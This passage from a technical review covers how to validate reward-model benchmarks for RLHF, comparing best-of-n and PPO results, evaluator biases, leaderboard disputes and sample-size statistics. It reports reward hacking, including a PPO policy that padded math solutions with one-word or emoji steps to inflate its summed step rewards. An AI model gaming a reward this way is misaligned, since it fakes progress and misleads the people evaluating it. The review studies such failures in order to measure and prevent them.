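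Fang and colleagues attribute the declines to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. The size of the scores may also have contributed. Fang and colleagues show that hard labels lead to wider score gaps than soft labels. These gaps seem wider than the evidence supports, because the model with hard labels has a Brier score of 0.295 on PPE's votes, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning every pair a probability of 50%. For the Gaussian model, the preference data don't determine the scale of the scores, because multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same number changes none of its predictions. If either model's scores were more spread out, a KL coefficient of 0.02 would have restrained its policy less. Repeating the PPO runs with all rewards scaled to the same spread would show how much this contributed to the declines.

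The two tests also used different sampling temperatures, 1.0 for best-of-n and 0.7 for PPO, so the best-of-n pool was probably more varied than the responses PPO trained on. The paper shows the outcomes as curves without final scores, which makes it hard to judge how large the declines were. Fang and colleagues' method, which adds rough labels for whether a response is good, average or bad, did better than the baselines in best-of-n and remained stable under PPO.

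Older studies show the same kind of discrepancy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* scored each response with five reward models and used the lowest score. Best-of-n showed no overoptimization even at n = 12,500. PPO without a KL penalty still overoptimized, though less than with a single reward model, and adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it. A developer who had seen only the best-of-n result might have left out the penalty.

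*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) used arithmetic puzzles in which a language model must combine N numbers to reach a target K. The starting policy solved 43.4% of puzzles like those in training. Best-of-5 selection raised this to 60.0% with the reward model and 61.9% with a perfect checker, so the reward model achieved about 90% of the possible gain. But under PPO, performance began to decline after a short period with this reward model, while it kept improving with the perfect checker.

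Best-of-n results on unfamiliar puzzles would have been a warning. With 20 candidates, accuracy was 12.7% when the reward model chose the answer and 26.9% when a perfect checker did. The paper suggests treating best-of-n accuracy as an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can achieve with the same reward model, but this doesn't hold in general, because Gao and colleagues' training runs reached a higher peak than best-of-n.

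Reinforcement learning sometimes uses reward scores in a way that best-of-n selection does not. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. These models can work well for selecting or searching among solutions. But adding the step scores to a reward for correct answers led PPO to produce a less accurate policy than it did with the correctness reward alone. The policy had learned to pad its solutions with unnecessary steps, some only a single word or an emoji, and one padded solution earned a total reward of 146.

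*Stop Summation* traces the problem to adding up the step rewards, which lets extra steps raise the total, and proposes using the minimum step reward instead. Gao, Xu and colleagues limited the gain from extra steps by capping or subtracting rewards, which stabilized training. Both remedies change how training uses the scores, so a bad PPO result doesn't always mean the reward model is useless.

### From a shortlist to a pilot run

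A clearly poor best-of-n result is a good reason to drop a reward model. Training starts with responses like those in the pool, so the same scoring errors would affect the first updates. Malik and colleagues' two reward models trained only on Skywork data did poorly in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Before dropping a reward model, it is worth checking that the pool contains both good and bad responses to most prompts. A slightly worse result isn't enough reason to drop one, since a somewhat less accurate reward model can still be better for training.

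A good best-of-n result is enough for a developer who only plans to use best-of-n with a similar n. For training, it doesn't show whether the gaps between the reward model's scores are a suitable size, or whether the model can judge responses that the starting policy rarely produces. Using unfamiliar prompts and a larger n makes the test harder and takes little extra effort. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also tested selection on responses from a second language model, because a policy's output changes during training. This check is useful, but another model's mistakes may be quite unlike those that training against a particular reward model encourages.

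A short reinforcement learning pilot tests this directly:

1. Choose the three to five best selectors and scale their scores to the same spread on the shared pool. Use the same scaling in the full run.
2. Train one policy with each, using the planned algorithm, starting policy and prompts.
3. At regular intervals, record the KL divergence, the reward, and the quality of the responses according to human votes, a correctness check or another independent grader.
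4. Drop any reward model whose reward keeps rising while the independent grade falls. Compare the rest at similar KL divergences, which is reasonable within a single training method.

Five pilots, each a tenth as long as Malik and colleagues' runs, would take 384 GPU hours, half as many as one full run. But a pilot that short may end before overoptimization begins. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, $d$, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so a tenth of the steps would reach only about a tenth of the full run's $d$.

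Lowering the penalty in the pilot lets the policy move further in the same time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, so a pilot with no penalty should show roughly what a longer, penalized run would eventually reach. They warn that the finding may depend on the training settings, so it is safer to also run at least one pilot with the planned penalty.

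The pilot runs also produce responses that the original pool lacked. Evaluators can grade a few hundred of these and rank them with each shortlisted reward model, which repeats the best-of-n test on the kind of output that training produces.

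## Systematic errors in the downstream evaluation

Every validation study treats some measurement of the policies as the truth, such as votes, a language model's verdicts or test scores. Random errors in that measurement mostly add noise to the comparison, and more data reduces their effect. But if the measurement errs in the same direction as the reward models, a benchmark can look valid because of the shared error. More data then makes the result more precise without correcting it.

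### A benchmark and a judge that both favor length

Suppose the people who labeled a benchmark tended to choose the longer answer. Reward models that favor length then get higher benchmark scores, and they also train policies that write longer answers. Suppose also that a judge grades five such policies and adds 4 points for every 50 words beyond 200, regardless of quality.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Policy's average answer, in words | True quality of the policy | Judge's score |
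|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 74 | 400 | 57 | 73 |
| Q | 71 | 350 | 60 | 72 |
| R | 68 | 300 | 58 | 66 |
| S | 65 | 250 | 56 | 60 |
| T | 62 | 200 | 59 | 59 |

The benchmark has a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the judge's scores and exactly 0 with true quality. The policy trained with the benchmark's top reward model gets the highest judge score, so the measured selection regret is zero, but the true regret is 3 points.

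If the measured outcome is true quality $q$ plus a bias $b$, its covariance with the benchmark score $x$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,\, q + b) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, q) + \mathrm{Cov}(x, b)$$

In the table, the first part is zero, and the whole relationship comes from the second. The second part can also be negative. If the judge favors long answers and the benchmark favors short ones, a good benchmark may look useless.

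Reward models can favor either longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), *RewardBench 2* scores from three reward models with 8 billion parameters had Spearman correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 with response length. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since better answers can be longer. It is also hard to remove. A length correction developed on other data raised one model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a scoring model with the opposite tendency. Among answers to the same problem that were equally right or wrong, its scores fell as length rose (a correlation of −0.43). Training on the uncorrected scores shortened the policy's answers by 35%, while training on the most heavily corrected scores lengthened them by 34%.

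### Votes adjusted for style

PPE's votes and the later verdicts on the policies came from the same website, so Frick and colleagues checked for a shared taste in style by recalculating the policies' Arena scores with style control. This adds the style of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma \cdot (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a policy's strength, $s$ describes the length and markdown formatting of its answer, and $\gamma$ is how much voters respond to those features. The adjusted score is the policy's strength after $\gamma$ accounts for the effect of style.

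Adjusting for length and formatting reduced the lead of Athene-RM-70B's policy over the starting policy from 38 points to 32, and that of Athene-RM-8B's from 31 to 26, so length and formatting accounted for about a sixth of each gain. The other policies' scores changed by 1 to 4 points relative to the starting policy, and the top six kept their order.

Frick and colleagues report that correlations fell slightly on the human preference set and did not change on the correctness set. They suggest that correctness may be the more robust measure once style is set aside. The correlations below come from the published accuracies and Arena scores.

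| Benchmark score | Correlation with Arena scores | Correlation with style-controlled scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, accuracy on human votes | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| PPE, accuracy on MATH | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| PPE, mean accuracy on the five checkable tests | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| RewardBench (eight reward models) | −0.89 | −0.89 |

On these figures, the correctness correlations also fall, but by slightly less. The difference may arise because Frick and colleagues' captions describe correlations between rankings, which style control hardly changed. With nine reward models, a drop of 0.05 compared with 0.02 or 0.03 is very weak evidence that one kind of score is more robust. Neither PPE's positive correlation nor RewardBench's negative one depends much on voters liking long, heavily formatted answers, which is the more useful result.

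However, style control covers only length and markdown, not tone, flattery or confidence. It also adjusts only the votes on the policies, so PPE's own labels still contain any preference users had for length. If a policy writes longer answers because they are more complete, the adjustment can also remove some of the credit it deserves for quality.

### Who votes, and on what

Votes measure what a particular group of people prefers on the prompts they enter. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the median voter cast a single vote, so no small group of enthusiasts decided the result. But most voters probably didn't check a long technical answer before choosing. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and domains popular on the site.

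Some of the gains that voters saw in the PPE experiment may be specific to Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a well-known critique of Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with a fixed training budget while varying the share of Arena data. Raising the share from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment is not evidence about human votes. The objection is fair, but the concern remains because Arena-Hard was designed to imitate Arena's prompts and rankings.

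Most of the dispute over Chatbot Arena is about whether it favors large developers and proprietary models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that large developers could test many unreleased models on the site and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also found that proprietary models appeared in more contests and that the site had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models. The version published at NeurIPS 2025 still includes the 27 private variants in its abstract.

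LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. The two sides also disagree about how much private testing inflates a score. Singh and colleagues report a simulated boost of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the size of the boost depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the developer's scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it.

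These complaints mostly don't apply to the PPE experiment, because Frick and colleagues published the scores of all nine policies, sampled the pairs evenly and collected the votes within one week. They matter much more for validation studies that use public leaderboard scores as the outcome.

### Language model judges

A language model judge is cheaper than crowd workers and can grade every checkpoint. Early studies found that judges agreed well with human raters but also favored long answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing.

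Position bias is the easiest of these errors to handle. If a judge favors the first answer and one policy's answer always comes first, that policy gains an unearned advantage. Averaging the judge's verdicts from both orders removes most of the effect.

Length bias varies with the judge and the task, so it is worth measuring before correcting. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between answer length and the judge's score, so a length correction would have changed little. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models, but the extra length did not raise its scores. The judge's scores had Spearman correlations of 0.57 to 0.79 with human ratings, depending on the model.

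Self-preference is harder to measure because a judge's own answers may deserve the higher scores it gives them. In *Play Favorites* (2025), which controls for answer quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher than they deserved, two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bias was small in absolute terms, but about as large as the 0.02-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o that the judges were supposed to measure. According to earlier work summarized in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges also favor models from their own family and models that behave like them.

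In a validation study, all the policies usually come from one starting model, so a judge that favors that model's family raises all their scores about equally. The bias is more likely to enter through the reward models. If GPT-4o labeled the preference data, the reward model learns GPT-4o's preferences, training passes them on to the policy, and a GPT judge then gives higher scores to responses that match them.

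The RewardBench 2 study has a mild form of this problem. Malik and colleagues trained many of their reward models on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged. GPT-4o also helped label the benchmark's Factuality and Safety domains, and AlpacaEval 2, one of the seven best-of-n tests, normally uses another GPT-4 model as its judge. The effect on the headline correlation is probably small, because the other six tests don't depend on a judge's preferences and a Factuality label counted only if Claude agreed with it. A study that used only AlpacaEval 2 as its outcome would be much more exposed to the problem.

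### Tasks with automatic checks

A program that compares answers with a key isn't biased by style, but it measures only what the test covers. For example, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward, using four random seeds for each penalty size. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, where it writes its own answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so an evaluation that measured only length and MMLU would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the damage.

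Grading programs also have to extract the answer from a response before they can check it. Malik and colleagues excluded DROP, a reading comprehension test, from their PPO evaluation because of problems extracting answers. When building the Math domain of RewardBench 2, they found that rounding, units and long-form answers caused problems for exact matching, and that a language model grader also made mistakes. Frick and colleagues found some MBPP-Plus instructions ambiguous, so they added sample test cases to the prompts and kept the remaining cases for grading.

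Grading errors become systematic when they depend on how a policy writes. PPE's prompts for MMLU-Pro and GPQA instruct the model to end with "the answer is" and a letter. Suppose one reward model gives higher scores to responses that close with a friendly remark, and its policy learns to end that way instead. If the grading program then misses 3% of the policy's correct answers, a policy that is right 60% of the time will have its measured accuracy lowered by 1.8 points, which is more than the 1.2 points separating the nine matched policies in Malik and colleagues' PPO study. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong for each policy will usually reveal the problem.

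As in best-of-n, a test that most policies answer almost perfectly shows little difference between a better reward model and a worse one. Errors in the answer key further reduce the score a policy can earn by answering correctly. If 3% of the key is wrong, a policy that makes no mistakes scores 97%, and a policy can score higher only by reproducing the errors.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

Reporting only the best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did, can introduce a bias even if every score is accurate.

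Suppose two training runs use different reward models. Five checkpoints from the first run score 57, 59, 60, 60 and 60, and five from the second score 58, 60, 58, 53 and 46. Both runs have a best score of 60, but their last scores are 14 points apart. Reporting only the best checkpoint hides the second run's collapse and makes the two reward models look equally good.

Taking the maximum also inflates the score, for the same reason that choosing among private variants inflates an Arena score. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on Chatbot Arena, and they scored 1052 and 1069. As LMArena pointed out, the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer allowed to keep only the higher score would still benefit from it. If test scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five equally good checkpoints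 is expected to score 0.6 points too high, and the best of twenty 0.9. Real checkpoints answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller.

Reporting the best checkpoint is still reasonable, because a careful developer would deploy something close to it and the last step of a run is an arbitrary place to stop. But the developer needs an independent measure of quality to find it. The best and last scores show the results a developer could get with and without careful monitoring. Publishing both takes no extra training, and the gap between them is a simple measure of instability.

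### Reducing the risk of a shared fault

The rule for choosing checkpoints should be written down before the first run starts. A reasonable rule is to try the same number of settings and checkpoints for every reward model, choose the checkpoint on half of the test questions, and report its score on the other half. Choosing the checkpoint then doesn't inflate the reported score, provided the two halves don't share questions.

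Any language model judge used in the study should come from a model family that didn't label the reward models' training data or the benchmark. A few hundred human comparisons can show whether the judge agrees with people equally well for every policy. Average agreement can be high even when the judge overrates one policy, as long as it is reliable for most of the others.

The simplest check for length bias is to compare only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. In the invented example above, this would remove the judge's bonus almost entirely. But it discards many pairs, and the prompts that remain may be unusual, so style control is the better choice when the policies differ greatly in length. Neither method detects a bias that has shifted from length to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction on at least two reference policies,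 with best-of-n or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

A baseline that always prefers the longer answer, like the one in PPE, is also a useful control for the outcome measure. In best-of-n, the baseline selects the longest of the 16 responses, which is then graded like any other choice. If the votes or the judge show a large gain over a random choice but a correctness check shows none, the votes or the judge are probably rewarding length.

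The best protection is to use several outcome measures with different faults, such as votes, a held-out judge and a set of checkable tasks, and to compute the benchmark's correlation with each one before averaging. Voters and judges may both favor confident prose, but it doesn't help code pass a unit test. If a benchmark predicts the votes and the judge's verdicts but not the checkable results, it may be measuring style or helpfulness that the tasks don't cover. Reading a few dozen answers from the policies on which the measures disagree most is usually the quickest way to tell which.

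## How many reward models, votes and training runs a study needs

Using several outcome measures protects a validation study against a shared bias, but the study can still be too small. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 votes, yet they computed their correlation from nine points, one for each reward model. More votes or benchmark items would make each point more precise, but adding points would require more reward models.

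### The interval around a correlation

Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a Pearson correlation $r$ measured on $m$ reward models. It stretches the correlation onto a scale where the sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{m-3}}$$

The formula $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ converts the two ends of the interval back to correlations. For PPE's headline correlation of 0.77 with nine reward models, $z$ is 1.02 and the margin is 1.96/√6 = 0.80. The interval runs from 0.22 to 1.82 on the stretched scale, or from 0.22 to 0.95 as a correlation, so PPE could predict these votes very well or rather poorly.

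The table applies the formula to results from earlier sections.

| Benchmark score and outcome | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, votes after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench, the same votes | 8 | −0.89 | −0.98 to −0.50 |
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Fidelity on HelpSteer3, PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
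| Label accuracy on HelpSteer3, PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |

RewardBench's negative result is on firmer statistical ground than PPE's positive one, because its interval stays well away from zero.

The formula assumes that the points follow a roughly bivariate normal distribution, and a single extreme reward model can violate that assumption. In the PPO study by Malik and colleagues, removing the worst of the 17 reward models lowers the correlation from 0.72 to 0.21, which is outside the interval the formula gives. Recomputing the correlation with each reward model left out in turn takes seconds and shows whether the result depends on one model.

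The formula also assumes that the reward models are independent, which makes the interval for the 113 too narrow. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, mostly by varying the learning rate, number of epochs and training data on a handful of base models, and the 113 in the best-of-n test presumably include many of these. Two reward models that differ only in learning rate will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds little information. If the 113 gave only as much information as 20 independent reward models, the interval would be 0.70 to 0.95. Bootstrapping whole families, so that reward models with the same base model and training data are resampled together, is better than guessing this number.

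### How many reward models to plan for

Before a study, the same transformation gives the number of reward models needed to detect a correlation. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true correlation is $\rho$,

$$m \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z(\rho)}\right)^2 + 3$$

| True correlation | Reward models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 7 |

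With nine reward models, a study has only about a 27% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Studies of this size that reach significance will tend to overstate the correlation, because only a value above 0.67 is significant.

Showing that a benchmark's correlation with outcomes is above zero is not enough to justify choosing that benchmark. Even with 50 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.88.

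Showing that one benchmark predicts better than another is harder still. Suppose two benchmarks have true correlations of 0.77 and 0.50 with the same outcomes, and a correlation of 0.50 with each other. A study would need about 53 reward models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard approximation for correlations that share an outcome. No study in the table that trained policies used close to that many.

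### Noise from votes and noise from training

A policy's measured score differs from the score it deserves for at least two reasons. Voters might have preferred a different policy on another day, and a second training run with the same reward model might have produced a different policy. Both kinds of noise pull the observed correlation toward zero, as does noise in the benchmark score:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

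Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the benchmark score and the outcome, meaning the share of each one's variance across reward models that isn't noise. This effect is called attenuation.

PPE's published scores are enough to estimate the noise from voting. The Arena scores of the nine trained policies have a variance of about 304. Their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 4.7 points each, or an error variance of 22. Vote error therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance, and the reliability is 0.93 if there is no other noise. Doubling the votes would raise the expected correlation from 0.77 to 0.78, and unlimited votes would raise it to 0.80.

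The benchmark scores add even less sampling error. With 16,038 pairs, it makes up only a few percent of the variance in the nine accuracies on human votes. Its share is larger in PPE's smaller categories, at least 8% on the 2,564 mathematics prompts.

Noise between training runs could easily be the larger problem, but its size is unknown here because each reward model had only one run. The table shows what would happen if scores from repeated runs with the same reward model had a standard deviation of 8 Arena points, a figure chosen only for illustration.

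| Design | Reliability with no run noise | Reliability with run noise of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| As carried out | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Twice as many votes | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Two runs per reward model, same total votes | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Votes can't remove run noise, because they measure more precisely a policy that itself came out better or worse by chance.

In the PPO study by Malik and colleagues, the policies trained with two apparently identical reward models differed by 0.8 points. Taken at face value, this gap implies a run-noise variance of 0.32, while the variance among all nine matched policies is only 0.15. One pair gives a very rough estimate, but it is compatible with the nine policies differing only by chance, in which case no benchmark could predict their order.

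When a study can afford only a fixed number of runs, adding reward models can be better than repeating runs. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the reliability of a single run is 0.72, and there is money for 18 runs. Training once with each of 18 reward models gives a 75% chance of a significant correlation, compared with 44% for training twice with each of nine. Using more reward models is still better even if the reliability of a single run is as low as 0.3.

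Repeats are more valuable for selection regret, because it depends on the best policy and noise biases it upward. If 13 reward models all truly improve a policy by 10 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of half a point, the highest-scoring policy will appear to have gained about 10.8 points. Any reward model the benchmark picks will then seem to lose about 8% of the available gain on average, even though the true loss is zero. Averaging three runs per reward model cuts this to about 5%.

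More votes also help determine which of two policies is better. The standard errors in PPE roughly indicate how many contests each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference.

| True difference in Arena score | Contests per policy |
|---|---|
| 40 points | 450 |
| 20 points | 1,800 |
| 10 points | 7,100 |
| 5 points | 29,000 |

Each vote counts as a contest for two policies, so ten policies with 1,800 contests each need 9,000 votes. PPE averaged 2,032 contests per model, which was enough to detect differences of about 20 points but not to rank the four reward models whose policies finished within 4 points of each other.

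### Many scores, few outcomes

Comparing PPE's 74 scores with only nine outcomes can easily produce a high correlation by chance. If all 74 scores were unrelated to the outcomes and to each other, any particular score would have a 0.8% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.77, but there would be a 43% chance that at least one did.

PPE's 74 scores overlap heavily, since accuracy on hard prompts and accuracy on all prompts share many of the same votes, so there are far fewer than 74 independent chances of a high result. If the 74 were worth ten independent scores, the chance of at least one reaching 0.77 by luck would be about 7%. Accuracy also does better than metrics that average over many judgments, a sensible pattern that luck is less likely to produce than a single high value. The 0.77 is therefore probably not a pure accident, but it's likely to be somewhat too high.

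The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of scores. With 74 scores and nine reward models, a correlation would need to reach 0.91 to be significant. This is too severe when scores overlap, and would have left PPE with no significant correlations. Naming one primary score before training starts is much better, because that score only needs to reach the ordinary correlation threshold of 0.67. The other scores are exploratory and need new reward models to confirm them.

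A larger sample reduces this problem. With 113 independent reward models, the best of 74 useless scores would typically have a correlation of only about 0.22.

### A narrow range of reward models

Testing only strong reward models, as Frick and colleagues did, lowers the correlation. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the benchmark scores to a fraction $u$ of its original size, the correlation becomes

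$$r_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.80 across all reward models falls to 0.55 when the range of benchmark scores is half as wide, and to 0.32 when it is a quarter as wide. The correlation falls because the differences between scores shrink while the noise stays the same. A one-point gap still predicts the same improvement, so the benchmark is no worse in the narrow range.

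Selecting reward models by benchmark score alone can shrink a positive correlation but can't make it negative, so range restriction doesn't by itself explain RewardBench's correlation of −0.89. There must be another cause, such as overfitting to the benchmark among the top-scoring models, or selection that also depended on some other quality.

Adding very poor reward models, such as those Malik and colleagues trained on reversed labels, raises the correlation by widening the range of benchmark scores. A study that includes them should report the correlation with and without them, along with the standard deviation of the benchmark scores, so that readers can compare it with studies whose scores cover a different range.

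### Six reward models in Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench*, released in April 2026, has most of these problems. Its claim to predict best-of-n and PPO results better than existing benchmarks is based on six reward models, three each from the Skywork-Reward-V2 and InternLM2 families. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger Qwen model graded its answers against each user's criteria.

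The accuracies in the table are averages over the benchmark's three domains.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

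The Spearman correlation is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be significant. Ranking the six at random gives a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

The paper also reports three metrics that give more weight to the top of the ranking. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is higher when the best reward models are near the top, and rank-biased overlap (RBO) measures how much two rankings overlap at each depth. The last two columns below give the averages for a random order and for an order with the best reward model first and the other five shuffled.

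| Metric | Best-of-16 | PPO | Random order | Only the top one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| RBO | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Spearman | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.43 |

The NDCG values are high almost entirely because the benchmark ranks InternLM2-7B first, which a random ranking does one time in six. The third top-weighted metric, a weighted version of Kendall's correlation, is 0.34 for best-of-16 and 0.48 for PPO. On all three metrics, the benchmark did slightly worse than the average for rankings that put InternLM2-7B first and order the rest at random.

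Two existing personalized benchmarks, built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, had Spearman correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, and neither ranked the right reward model first. *Personalized RewardBench* had zero selection regret under both methods and may well be better, but six reward models are too few to establish that.

The paper's section on significance tests gives 95% intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on 767 to 1,074 pairs per domain, and concludes that the rankings are robust despite the small number of models. Those intervals show how precisely the benchmark measures each of these six reward models, but not what would happen with six different ones. They don't fully support the ranking either, since the two smaller Skywork models differ by only 0.1 points on average.

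A single reward model can also change the correlation substantially with so few reward models. InternLM2-1.8B ranks last on the benchmark, not far above chance, but second in both downstream tests. Without it, the Spearman correlation rises to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. The Spearman correlation is higher under PPO only because the two larger Skywork models swap fourth and fifth place. The paper interprets the higher correlations under PPO as a sign that the benchmark's advantage grows with training.

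The PPO results look noisy too. The runs had no KL penalty, and the policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two domains. The untrained policy scored 0.15 on lifestyle questions. If the score had stayed there after training, Skywork-V2-8B would have ranked last, and the Spearman correlation for PPO would have been 0.09 instead of 0.37. Repeating a few runs would have shown whether this result is typical for the reward model.

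### What different designs cost

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough example of repeated training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and ran each combination three times, for 156 runs in total. To make this many runs feasible, they chose small policies and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an online algorithm that uses fewer resources than PPO. Another reward model supplied the gold reward, so the main results needed no human votes.

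| Study | Reward models | Training runs | How it measured the outcome | Responses scored by each reward model outside training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0 | Seven standard tests | 16 per prompt |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 9 | 12,190 human votes | 128,000 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 17 reported | Nine standard tests | None |
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n and PPO | 10 | 10 for the main PPO result | Gold reward | About 3.5 million |
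| *Personalized RewardBench*, best-of-16 and PPO | 6 | One reported result per reward model and domain | Language model judge | About 45,000 |
| Shang and colleagues, RLOO | 13 | 156 | Gold reward | None for the main outcome |

Malik and colleagues report 17 PPO runs at 768 GPU hours each, or about 13,000 GPU hours in total. This total excludes the runs with other settings from which they chose the best checkpoints. For offline DPO, nine reward models each scored 128,000 responses, producing more than a million scores, but each training run used only 8,000 pairs.

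The 156 runs give only 13 data points per policy, one for each reward model, and a Spearman correlation on 13 points has to reach about 0.56 to be significant. The correlations Shang and colleagues found between ranking accuracy and the gold reward gained in training were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Taken one policy at a time, these are compatible with no relationship or with a moderately strong one. For example, an observed correlation of 0.4 has an approximate confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.78. Using four policies shows whether a result depends on the policy, which no other study in the table tests with training runs. But all four correlations use the same 13 reward models, so a different set could change them all together.

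### Spending a fixed budget

Validating a benchmark requires a different study design from choosing a reward model. Validation needs results for reward models across the whole range of scores, including those that perform badly. When choosing a reward model, it makes sense to drop bad candidates as early as possible.

For validation, suppose the budget covers 30 full training runs.

1. Score as many reward models as possible on the benchmark and on one graded best-of-n pool. Neither step requires a training run.
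2. Choose 24 of them, spread evenly over the range of scores that developers would consider, with no more than two or three from any family.
3. Write down the primary benchmark score, the outcome measure and the rule for choosing checkpoints.
4. Train one policy with each of the 24.
5. Use the remaining six runs to repeat training with six of the reward models, drawn from across the range, using new random seeds.

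Using six of the 30 training runs as repeats reduces the number of different reward models from 30 to 24, which lowers the study's chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 from 81% to 71%. But without repeats, a low correlation is impossible to interpret, because it could mean that the benchmark is bad or that the outcomes are too noisy for any benchmark to predict. Six pairs of runs give a rough but usable estimate of the noise. If the study uses votes to measure the outcome, about 1,800 contests per policy are enough for this purpose, and fewer would be enough if the policies differ as much as they did in PPE.

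Malik and colleagues used 768 GPU hours for a PPO run, so 30 such runs would take about 23,000 GPU hours. A smaller policy or an algorithm that needs less compute would reduce this, and a study of 24 reward models on a small policy is probably more informative than one of six on a large policy. The small policy should still be similar enough to the intended one for the results to transfer.

For choosing a reward model, early elimination saves about a third of the cost in this example with 12 candidates:

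| Stage | Reward models | Training | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | Up to a quarter of the full length | 3 |
| Second | Best 6 | Continue to half | 1.5 |
| Third | Best 3 | Continue to the end | 1.5 |
| Repeat | Best 2 | Full run with a new seed | 2 |

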